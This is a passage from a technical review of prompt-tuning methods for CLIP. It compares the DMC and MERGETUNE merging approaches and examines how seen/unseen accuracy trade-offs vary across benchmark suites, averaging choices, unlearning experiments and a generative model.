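At α = 0.2 the mixture is 0.8, the same value that a single parameter reached with λ = 0.8. In this example, two parameters therefore offer no better compromise than one, and only let the user choose it after training.

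Marouf and colleagues acknowledge this and note that, with many parameters, the mixtures need not match the single-prompt compromises. But more parameters do not guarantee an improvement. If both losses are convex (bowl-shaped), no other setting can lower both losses below their values at the minimum of their weighted sum. A gain would have to come from losses that are not convex, from mixed class embeddings that no single prompt could produce, or from the fact that neither loss directly measures unseen accuracy.

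### How DMC trains and mixes two prompts

DMC starts from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as MERGETUNE:

1. Copy the fine-tuned prompt twice. One copy becomes the specialisation prompt and the other the generalisation prompt.
2. Train the specialisation prompt with cross-entropy on the seen classes. A small extra penalty, called the Visual Anchor, keeps its predicted probabilities close to zero-shot CLIP's.
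3. Train the generalisation prompt to keep its class embeddings close to those of the hand-written prompt.
4. At every step, draw a random α between 0 and 1, mix the two sets of class embeddings and add the cross-entropy of the mixed classifier to the loss.
5. After training, mix the class embeddings once with α = 0.20 and store the result.

The mixture in steps 4 and 5 is

f(α) = normalise(f_gen + α(f_spec − f_gen))

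where f_gen and f_spec are the class embeddings from the two prompts and normalising restores each vector to length one. The full loss is

L = L_CE(f_spec) + 0.5 · L_VA + 8 · R(f_gen) + 4 · (average over α of L_CE(f(α)))

L_VA is the Visual Anchor. The last term creates a low-loss path between the two prompts. DMC mixes embeddings rather than prompts because the text encoder is nonlinear, so a straight line between two prompts would not give a straight line between classifiers. Classifying an image takes the same amount of compute as with one prompt.

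The last term also sends cross-entropy gradients to both prompts, so the two objectives are not fully separated. Training the generalisation prompt still involves a trade-off between classifying the seen classes and staying close to zero-shot CLIP.

In experiments on four datasets, removing the distance penalty made the two prompts nearly the same and DMC worse than MERGETUNE on every dataset. Replacing the trained generalisation prompt with the fixed zero-shot embeddings lowered the harmonic mean by 1.8 points on StanfordCars, 2.5 on Flowers102 and 7.4 on EuroSAT. The Visual Anchor added only 0.11 points on average.

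### Gains over MERGETUNE and the failure on MMA

Marouf and colleagues reran MERGETUNE in their own code to compare it with DMC. In this table, each figure is the average of eleven per-dataset harmonic means, and the results for the two merging methods are averages of three runs:

| Starting method | Published, without merging | MERGETUNE, rerun | DMC | DMC's gain over MERGETUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
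| CoOp | 70.83 | 76.45 | 77.23 | +0.78 |
| KgCoOp | 76.71 | 76.43 | 76.76 | +0.33 |
| MMA | 79.72 | 72.58 | 73.16 | +0.58 |

DMC beat the rerun of MERGETUNE on nine of eleven datasets when starting from CoOp and on eight when starting from KgCoOp. The comparison gives DMC a slight advantage, because Marouf and colleagues tested DMC at the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out images of seen classes but tested MERGETUNE at the end of training.

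With KgCoOp, the rerun of MERGETUNE scored 0.28 points below the published KgCoOp result and DMC scored only 0.05 above it, so the extra training brought almost no gain. Wang and colleagues had reported a higher average harmonic mean for MERGETUNE with KgCoOp on the ten datasets other than ImageNet, at 78.18, compared with 76.79 in the rerun and 77.12 for DMC. With CoOp, the same averages are 77.37, 76.81 and 77.66, so DMC leads the published version of MERGETUNE by 0.29 points.

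Both methods failed on MMA, which trains adapters instead of prompts. The average cosine similarity between DMC's two sets of class embeddings was 0.996, so changing α had almost no effect. Marouf and colleagues then increased the factor that multiplies the generalisation adapter's output. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 separated the two sets slightly and improved the harmonic mean on Flowers102 from 76.37 to 79.18. Raising it to 0.1 separated them further but lowered the harmonic mean to 73.78, as the model overfitted to the seen classes. The published MMA scores 85.48 on that dataset.

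The collapse does not explain why the rerun of MERGETUNE also did badly when applied to MMA. It averaged only about a point above zero-shot CLIP, whereas Wang and colleagues reported a small improvement over MMA. The rerun seems to have lost most of what MMA had learned, so these runs are weak evidence about whether merging can work with adapters.

### Has the frontier moved?

Marouf and colleagues claim that DMC shifts the frontier, the set of best attainable pairs of seen and unseen accuracy. Shifting the frontier means reaching pairs that are better on both, rather than moving along it by gaining one at the expense of the other.

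The best evidence is a set of curves showing seen and unseen accuracy as α varies, averaged over three runs. On Caltech101, SUN397, UCF101 and EuroSAT, some of DMC's mixtures beat MERGETUNE on both accuracies. StanfordCars has the most reliable gain in harmonic mean, from 73.38 to 75.21, with a standard deviation between runs of at most 0.37. EuroSAT has a larger gain of 2.30 points, but its standard deviation is more than 3.6.

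However, these comparisons use a whole curve for DMC but only one point for MERGETUNE. A fair test would also vary MERGETUNE's λ on every dataset. Marouf and colleagues varied it on only two datasets, with one run per setting, and the harmonic mean improved by at most 0.26 points. They also tried seven changes to the single-prompt loss on the same two datasets, and the best gained 0.40 points on one of them. In one run on Flowers102, DMC gained 0.86 points over MERGETUNE.

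That gain did not hold up over three runs. On Flowers102, a single prompt trained with MERGETUNE's loss at λ = 10 averaged 84.24. DMC without the Visual Anchor averaged 84.15 with its usual settings, even when α was chosen for each run using the test results. On Caltech101, DMC scored 0.36 points higher.

Marouf and colleagues also report that DMC raised both seen and unseen accuracy on nine of the eleven datasets when starting from CoOp, counting the best of three DMC runs. The MERGETUNE figures beside them are identical to the three-run averages that Wang and colleagues published, so the comparison favours DMC. Even so, when starting from KgCoOp, DMC raised both accuracies on only four datasets.

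Extra trainable parameters alone do not explain the results. A CoOp prompt with 16 vectors has twice as many parameters as DMC's two prompts together, yet it scored between 1.07 and 5.07 points lower on four datasets. That larger prompt had no distance penalty, so the test does not show how a larger MERGETUNE prompt would compare.

The evidence supports a small improvement by DMC over MERGETUNE for CoOp prompts, clearest on StanfordCars. It does not show that a single set of prompts can do no better. PromptSRC also trains one set of prompts on a combined loss, and its harmonic mean, averaged in the same way, is 79.77, which is 2.5 points higher than DMC's best result. However, PromptSRC has the advantage of prompts in both encoders.

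### Choosing α without unseen classes

A user still has to choose how to mix DMC's two prompts. Marouf and colleagues chose a mixing weight of α = 0.20 from results on Flowers102 and Caltech101, including their unseen classes, and used it for every dataset. On eight other datasets, it scored on average 0.18 points below the best α for each dataset. Of the 55 pairs of datasets that could have been used to choose α, 47 gave a value between 0.15 and 0.25. The worst pair, Food101 and ImageNet, gave 0.45, which lost 1.19 points on the remaining datasets.

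Choosing α using only images of seen classes gave much worse results. Accuracy on held-out images of those classes keeps rising with α, so this method selects a value near 1, at the specialised end. On Flowers102 it lost between 3.5 and 7.2 points in two sets of runs. Splitting the seen classes in half and treating one half as unseen failed in the same way, because the prompts had been trained on both halves.

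A more realistic simulation would hold some classes out of training, as pseudo cross-validation does for γ. None of the eight selection rules that Marouf and colleagues tried does this. Doing so would require repeating both the original fine-tuning and the merging for every split of the classes.

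## How results differ between benchmark suites

The merging methods of 2026 differ by less than a point on average, but results vary far more across the datasets being averaged. With the same encoder and 16 images per class, CoOp lowered accuracy on unseen classes by 0.3 points on ImageNet and 21.5 points on UCF101, a dataset of human actions.

### The spread within the eleven-dataset suite

This table gives restricted accuracy for zero-shot CLIP and then for CoOp on the same classes, from the half-and-half test by Zhou and colleagues. The datasets with the largest drop on unseen classes come first:

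| Dataset | Seen classes | Unseen classes | Change on unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 70.53 → 84.69 | 77.50 → 56.05 | −21.45 |
| DTD | 53.24 → 79.44 | 59.90 → 41.18 | −18.72 |
| Flowers102 | 72.08 → 97.60 | 77.80 → 59.67 | −18.13 |
| StanfordCars | 63.37 → 78.12 | 74.89 → 60.40 | −14.49 |
| FGVCAircraft | 27.19 → 40.44 | 36.29 → 22.30 | −13.99 |
| SUN397 | 69.36 → 80.60 | 75.35 → 65.89 | −9.46 |
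| EuroSAT | 56.48 → 92.19 | 64.05 → 54.74 | −9.31 |
| Food101 | 90.10 → 88.33 | 91.22 → 82.26 | −8.96 |
| Caltech101 | 96.84 → 98.00 | 94.00 → 89.81 | −4.19 |
| OxfordPets | 91.17 → 93.67 | 97.26 → 95.29 | −1.97 |
| ImageNet | 72.43 → 76.47 | 68.14 → 67.88 | −0.26 |

CoOp's average gain of 13 points on seen classes and average loss of 11 on unseen classes are close to its results on StanfordCars and FGVCAircraft, but not on most of the other datasets. On Food101, the learned prompt was less accurate than the hand-written one on both seen and unseen classes.

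Percentage points alone also don't show how much a drop matters. On FGVCAircraft, CoOp lost 14 points, or 39% of CLIP's accuracy. On Food101 it lost only 9 points, but its error rate doubled, from 8.8% to 17.7%. A user who relies on a nearly perfect classifier may care more about the Food101 drop.

How well remedies work also varies between datasets. CoCoOp recovered 17.4 of the 21.5 points that CoOp had lost on UCF101, but only 1.4 of the 14.0 on FGVCAircraft. Zhou and colleagues found that FGVCAircraft benefits from longer prompts, and both methods used only four context vectors in this comparison.

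### A gap between seen and unseen accuracy is not a loss

Many papers report seen and unseen accuracy after training but omit the zero-shot figures. One example is *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give the attacker's chosen answer. For comparison with tampered models, the researchers trained a clean CoCoOp model on each of ten datasets from the suite. The EuroSAT model scored 91.14% on seen classes and 47.54% on unseen ones, a gap of 43.6 points.

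That gap has three parts:

gap after training = gap before training + gain on seen classes + loss on unseen classes

With the zero-shot figures of Zhou and colleagues, the sum for EuroSAT is −7.6 + 34.7 + 16.5 = 43.6. Well under half of the gap is accuracy that CLIP had and lost. The same calculation for other datasets gives these results:

| Dataset | CoCoOp, seen | CoCoOp, unseen | Gap | Zero-shot CLIP, unseen | Loss on unseen |
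|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 91.14 | 47.54 | 43.60 | 64.05 | 16.51 |
| Flowers102 | 94.30 | 73.62 | 20.68 | 77.80 | 4.18 |
| ImageNet | 76.05 | 69.39 | 6.66 | 68.14 | −1.25 |
| OxfordPets | 95.68 | 96.66 | −0.98 | 97.26 | 0.60 |
| Average of ten | 82.19 | 70.29 | 11.90 | 74.15 | 3.86 |

On ImageNet, fine-tuning raised accuracy on unseen classes, but it is lower than on seen classes. On OxfordPets, unseen classes score higher than seen ones, even though fine-tuning slightly lowered their accuracy. The comparison is valid only if both papers split the classes in the same way, which is likely because their scores on seen classes are similar.

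Prompt tuning has low unseen scores on DTD, EuroSAT and FGVCAircraft, from which Jindal and colleagues infer that it is less effective for these datasets. But zero-shot CLIP also has its three lowest unseen scores on them, so the scores are low partly because the classes are hard.

The loss in unseen accuracy on a single dataset is uncertain too. CoCoOp's unseen accuracy on EuroSAT was 60.04% in the original paper, an average of three runs, and 47.54% in the later one. On FGVCAircraft it was 23.71% in the original and 31.97% in the later paper. CoCoOp therefore loses much more accuracy on aircraft than on satellite images in the first paper, and the reverse in the second. The two papers' averages over the ten datasets differ by only 1.2 points.

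Even a real drop in accuracy can have a cause other than training on too few classes. In *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP*, Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued to train CLIP on millions of varied image-text pairs from the web, with no seen classes in the usual sense. Accuracy on ImageNet fell sharply in the first epoch, and the same happened when they trained a model on its own pretraining data. They attribute the fall to the optimiser, which keeps running estimates of the gradient and starts with poor ones. When they first collected these estimates with the model's weights frozen, training improved the model. Their analysis concerns CLIP's contrastive loss, so it may not apply to cross-entropy training on a few classes.

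### Which VTAB?

A "VTAB score" can refer to several different tests. The original benchmark has 19 tasks with training images for every class, so it cannot measure the trade-off between accuracy on seen and unseen classes. Tu and colleagues used nine of the tasks to test fine-tuning on only some of the classes, and Mai and colleagues used eight, leaving out SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

Leaving out SVHN raises zero-shot CLIP's average over all classes from 52.8% to 58.3%, because CLIP gets only 8.8% on that dataset. The fine-tuned model's average rises less, from 60.3% to 62.8%, because fine-tuning improved accuracy over all classes most on SVHN. The gain from fine-tuning therefore shrinks from 7.5 points to 4.5, while the loss on unseen classes grows slightly, from 17.5 points to 18.3. Comparing the zero-shot average from one paper with the fine-tuned average from the other would give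 a gain of either 2.0 or 10.0 points.

DataComp, a benchmark collection for CLIP models, uses another selection of VTAB tasks. Mehta and colleagues report a 1.2% gain on DataComp for SigLIP. This gain measures how much a general-purpose model improved on average over many label sets, so it cannot be compared with a change in unseen accuracy after training on half of one label set.

### Differences between the VTAB studies and the eleven-dataset suite

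The eleven-dataset test and VTAB share six datasets, but their results on those datasets still differ. After training on half of DTD's texture classes, CoOp lost 18.7 points on the unseen classes in the eleven-dataset test. In the partial-class VTAB experiments, full fine-tuning lost 3 points by restricted accuracy and 31 by joint accuracy. All three figures are correct, but they come from different training methods and accuracy measures.

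The difference between 3 and 31 comes from how the results are counted, because both figures describe the same kind of model. The difference between 3 and 19 has several possible causes that no experiment has separated. The VTAB experiments use full training sets instead of 16 images per class, train the whole image encoder instead of a prompt, use ViT-B/32 instead of ViT-B/16, and divide each dataset's classes differently.

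The last two causes affect accuracy even before fine-tuning. On five unseen EuroSAT classes, where random guessing gives 20%, zero-shot CLIP scored 64.05% in one setting and 32.9% in the other.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives some idea of the encoder's effect. They tested CLIP, CoOp and CoCoOp on DOSCO-2k, a set of seven recognition datasets in which the test pictures show the objects in different surroundings from the training pictures. These are the averages:

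| Image encoder | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.9 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 62.8 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 72.7 |

Every score was four to five points higher with ViT-B/16 than with ViT-B/32, but CoOp's gain over zero-shot CLIP hardly changed, at 5.3 points with ViT-B/32 and 6.1 with ViT-B/16. Changes from the zero-shot baseline therefore seem to carry over between these two encoders better than raw scores do. The ranking of methods is less stable, since CoCoOp beats CoOp with ResNet-50 but trails it with the other three encoders. Every class in this test had training images, so the results do not show whether losses on unseen classes depend on the encoder in the same way.

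### How averaging changes a ranking

Zero-shot CLIP and CoOp have almost the same harmonic mean across the suite's eleven datasets, so removing one dataset can change which one leads. Without EuroSAT, zero-shot CLIP leads 72.86 to 71.83. Without UCF101, CoOp leads 72.04 to 71.48. Neither the number of datasets nor the selection is inherently right for a particular user.

The order of averaging can also reverse a close result. PromptSRC beats MMA by 79.97 to 79.87 when accuracies are averaged across the eleven datasets before taking the harmonic mean. But MMA leads by 79.80 to 79.77 when the harmonic mean is calculated for each dataset from the published accuracies and then averaged.

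One table can even contain both kinds of average. KgCoOp scores slightly higher with DMC, the method of Marouf and colleagues, when both figures are averaged the same way, but their main results list KgCoOp at 77.01 without DMC and 76.76 with it.

Random variation is larger than many of these differences. When Marouf and colleagues reran CoOp, its harmonic mean had a standard deviation between runs of 0.60 points on Caltech101 and 5.75 on EuroSAT. Each dataset counts for one eleventh of the average, so EuroSAT alone would give the average a standard deviation of about half a point per run. By comparison, DMC's average gains over MERGETUNE for prompts were 0.78 and 0.33 points.

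Small test sets add further noise. Longjohn and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which two models are compared on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both models have a true accuracy of 50% on every task, except that model B's is 52.5% on the smallest. In a simulated test, model B gets 115 of those 200 questions right and model A gets 100. Longjohn and colleagues then use bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new test sets at random from the old questions and recalculating the averages. The 95% interval for A's average minus B's runs from −5.9 to +1.0 points, so the test does not establish that B is better. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small task, which counts as much as the large ones in the average.

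Comparing models on the same questions gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores. If the two models' average scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference is about 70% of what it would be for independent scores. But Longjohn and colleagues note that bootstrapping the test questions does not capture variation between training runs. That variation may be the larger problem with 80 training images, as on EuroSAT.

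### Predicting which datasets will suffer

A user would like to know before training how much accuracy a dataset's unseen classes will lose. Niss and colleagues tested two measures of how hard a task is for CLIP, both calculated from the zero-shot embeddings. One is the average cosine similarity between each image and the text for its correct class. The other is the silhouette score, which here measures how far apart the clusters of image and text embeddings are.

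To calculate the silhouette score, let a be a point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the final score is the average over all points. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, for instance, then s = 0.375. A score near 0 means that the clusters overlap, and a score near 1 means that they are well separated. A high score therefore suggests that CLIP places a dataset's pictures far from its class names, leaving more for fine-tuning to correct. Calculating it requires class names and pictures but no labels.

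Niss and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on several datasets and compared the silhouette score and cosine similarity before training with how much each changed during training. The relationship was statistically significant for the silhouette score (p = 0.001) but not for cosine similarity (p = 0.071). Both measures were moderately correlated with accuracy. Gains on the training task roughly followed the silhouette score, as did forgetting on other datasets after training on cars, traffic signs or house numbers.

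This is weak evidence for a predictor. If fine-tuning brings every dataset to a similar final score, the datasets that start furthest away must change most, so a strong relationship between starting value and change is partly a mathematical consequence. A p-value below 0.05 for one measure and above 0.05 for the other also does not show that the first is better. Niss and colleagues used only three training datasets to study forgetting, and they measured it on other datasets, which have their own label sets. Whether the silhouette score predicts losses on unseen classes of the same dataset is untested.

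Across the eleven datasets, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the unseen classes correlates only weakly with CoOp's loss of accuracy on them (−0.38). CoOp's gain on the seen classes is a better predictor of that loss, with a correlation of 0.57, or 0.80 without EuroSAT. The partial-class VTAB experiments showed the same pattern. A user can measure the gain on seen classes with held-out images, but only after training. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only eleven datasets, and a single dataset can depart far from the pattern, as EuroSAT does.

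### Training on ImageNet and testing on other datasets

To check whether any method preserves all of CLIP's abilities, Wang and colleagues compared methods trained on ImageNet and tested on the other ten datasets. Among earlier prompt and adapter methods that use no outside knowledge, such as a larger teacher model, none beat zero-shot CLIP on all eleven datasets. Their scores and those of Zhou and colleagues for CoCoOp give these totals for the ten datasets other than ImageNet:

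| Method | Average accuracy | Datasets below zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 65.24 | |
| CoOp | 63.88 | 7 of 10 |
| CoCoOp | 65.74 | 3 of 10 |
| KgCoOp | 65.51 | 4 of 10 |
| MMA, rerun | 65.41 | 5 of 10 |
| KgCoOp with MERGETUNE | 66.53 | 1 of 10 |
| MMA with MERGETUNE | 66.30 | 1 of 10 |
| PromptKD | 71.33 | 0 of 10 |

CoCoOp, KgCoOp and MMA all beat CLIP on average but do worse than CLIP on at least StanfordCars, FGVCAircraft and EuroSAT. CoOp also does worse than CLIP on these three datasets. Some of the shortfalls are so small that they could be noise, such as 0.29 points for KgCoOp on StanfordCars, but those on EuroSAT are between 1.9 and 4.6 points.

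MMA with MERGETUNE trails CLIP on EuroSAT in Wang and colleagues' table, although they write that it surpasses CLIP on every dataset. PromptKD beats CLIP on all ten datasets.

CoOp loses far less in this test than in the half-and-half one. Its average loss is 1.4 points after training on ImageNet and 11.0 after training on half of each dataset's own classes. On UCF101 the losses are 1.1 and 21.5 points, although one would expect training on human actions to prepare a model for other human actions better than training on ImageNet's dogs and household objects. A likely explanation is that a prompt trained to separate 1,000 varied classes cannot specialise as much as one trained to separate 50 related classes. Training a CoOp prompt on EuroSAT's five seen classes lowered accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 points, which fits this explanation. However, the label sets also differ, since the ImageNet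 test uses all of a dataset's classes and the other test uses half.

### Removing the test classes from CLIP

CLIP has probably met the unseen classes of all these tests in pretraining. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tried to find out how much that earlier acquaintance contributes to results. They could not retrain CLIP without the test classes, so they used unlearning, which edits a trained model to remove particular knowledge:

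1. For every weight, they estimate how much it matters for the classes to be forgotten (F_forget) and for a few other datasets whose classes the model should keep (F_keep). The estimate comes from the squared gradients of the loss.
2. If F_forget is more than α times F_keep, they multiply the weight by λ · F_keep / F_forget, or leave it unchanged if that factor exceeds 1.
3. They leave all other weights as they were.

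With invented values of α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with F_forget = 50 and F_keep = 2 shrinks to 4% of its size, while a weight with F_forget = 15 and F_keep = 2 stays the same.

After this treatment, CLIP had almost no zero-shot accuracy on the forgotten dataset. Kravets and colleagues then trained 13 existing methods on 1 to 16 labelled images per class, for seven datasets. CoOp's accuracy, averaged over datasets and numbers of images, fell from 71.4% with the ordinary CLIP to 15.3% with the edited one. The average drop for the 13 methods was about 55 points. These are some of the accuracies with the edited model:

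| Method | 1 image per class | 4 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | 3.9 | 5.7 | 11.2 |
| KgCoOp | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.9 |
| MaPLe | 3.2 | 6.3 | 14.6 |
| CoOp | 8.1 | 15.7 | 22.0 |
| PromptSRC | 11.2 | 19.8 | 29.2 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 7.9 | 19.0 | 30.4 |
| SEPRES | 32.7 | 58.2 | 76.9 |

SEPRES is a new method by Kravets and colleagues that adapts the model both inside the encoders and near the output.

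KgCoOp and CoCoOp are more accurate than CoOp on unseen classes in the half-and-half test, but less accurate here. KgCoOp penalizes departures from CLIP's original class embeddings, which helps only if those embeddings are good. PromptSRC has a similar penalty and still beats CoOp, perhaps because it trains prompts in both the image and text encoders.

The experiment shows that high few-shot scores on the standard datasets depend heavily on what CLIP learned about those classes in pretraining. Most prompt methods seem to select and refine that knowledge, and they learn a new class poorly from a few images. Zero-shot CLIP's 74.22% accuracy on the "unseen" halves is therefore weak evidence of how well CLIP would recognize a newly discovered species or a new disease.

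The experiment does not measure the trade-off between accuracy on seen and unseen classes, because every test class had training images and so counts as seen. It therefore does not show how fine-tuning would affect other classes. Unlearning may also damage a model in ways that never having learned a class would not, for example by weakening features that a new class needs. To check this, Kravets and colleagues trained small sets of CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, some with all the classes and some with certain classes left out. The few-shot methods followed a similar trend on the models trained without those classes. For a user whose classes are common on the web, pretraining on them is an advantage rather than a flaw in the test.

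### A generative model that improves on both groups

The trade-off varies between types of vision-language model. In *Fine-R1*, He, Geng and Peng (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that generates text answers about images, to distinguish similar subcategories, such as bird species and car models, using four images per seen class.

The model first learns from 404 worked examples that describe the picture, list likely subcategories, compare them and choose one. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers. During reinforcement learning, the method also shows the model a picture from the most similar other subcategory and trains it to respond differently to the two pictures.

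On six datasets, the finished model beat both general models of the same type and CLIP-like models on seen and unseen subcategories. When it chose from a list of names, it averaged 8.51 points above the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 4.27 above SigLIP-L. When it had to produce the name without a list, its lead over Qwen2.5-VL was 23.75 points. He and colleagues found that the model's visual features and its knowledge of the subcategories had hardly changed, and conclude that training improved its use of the knowledge it already had. Plain supervised fine-tuning did much worse on unseen subcategories, scoring 15.59 points below the full method for the 3-billion-parameter model.
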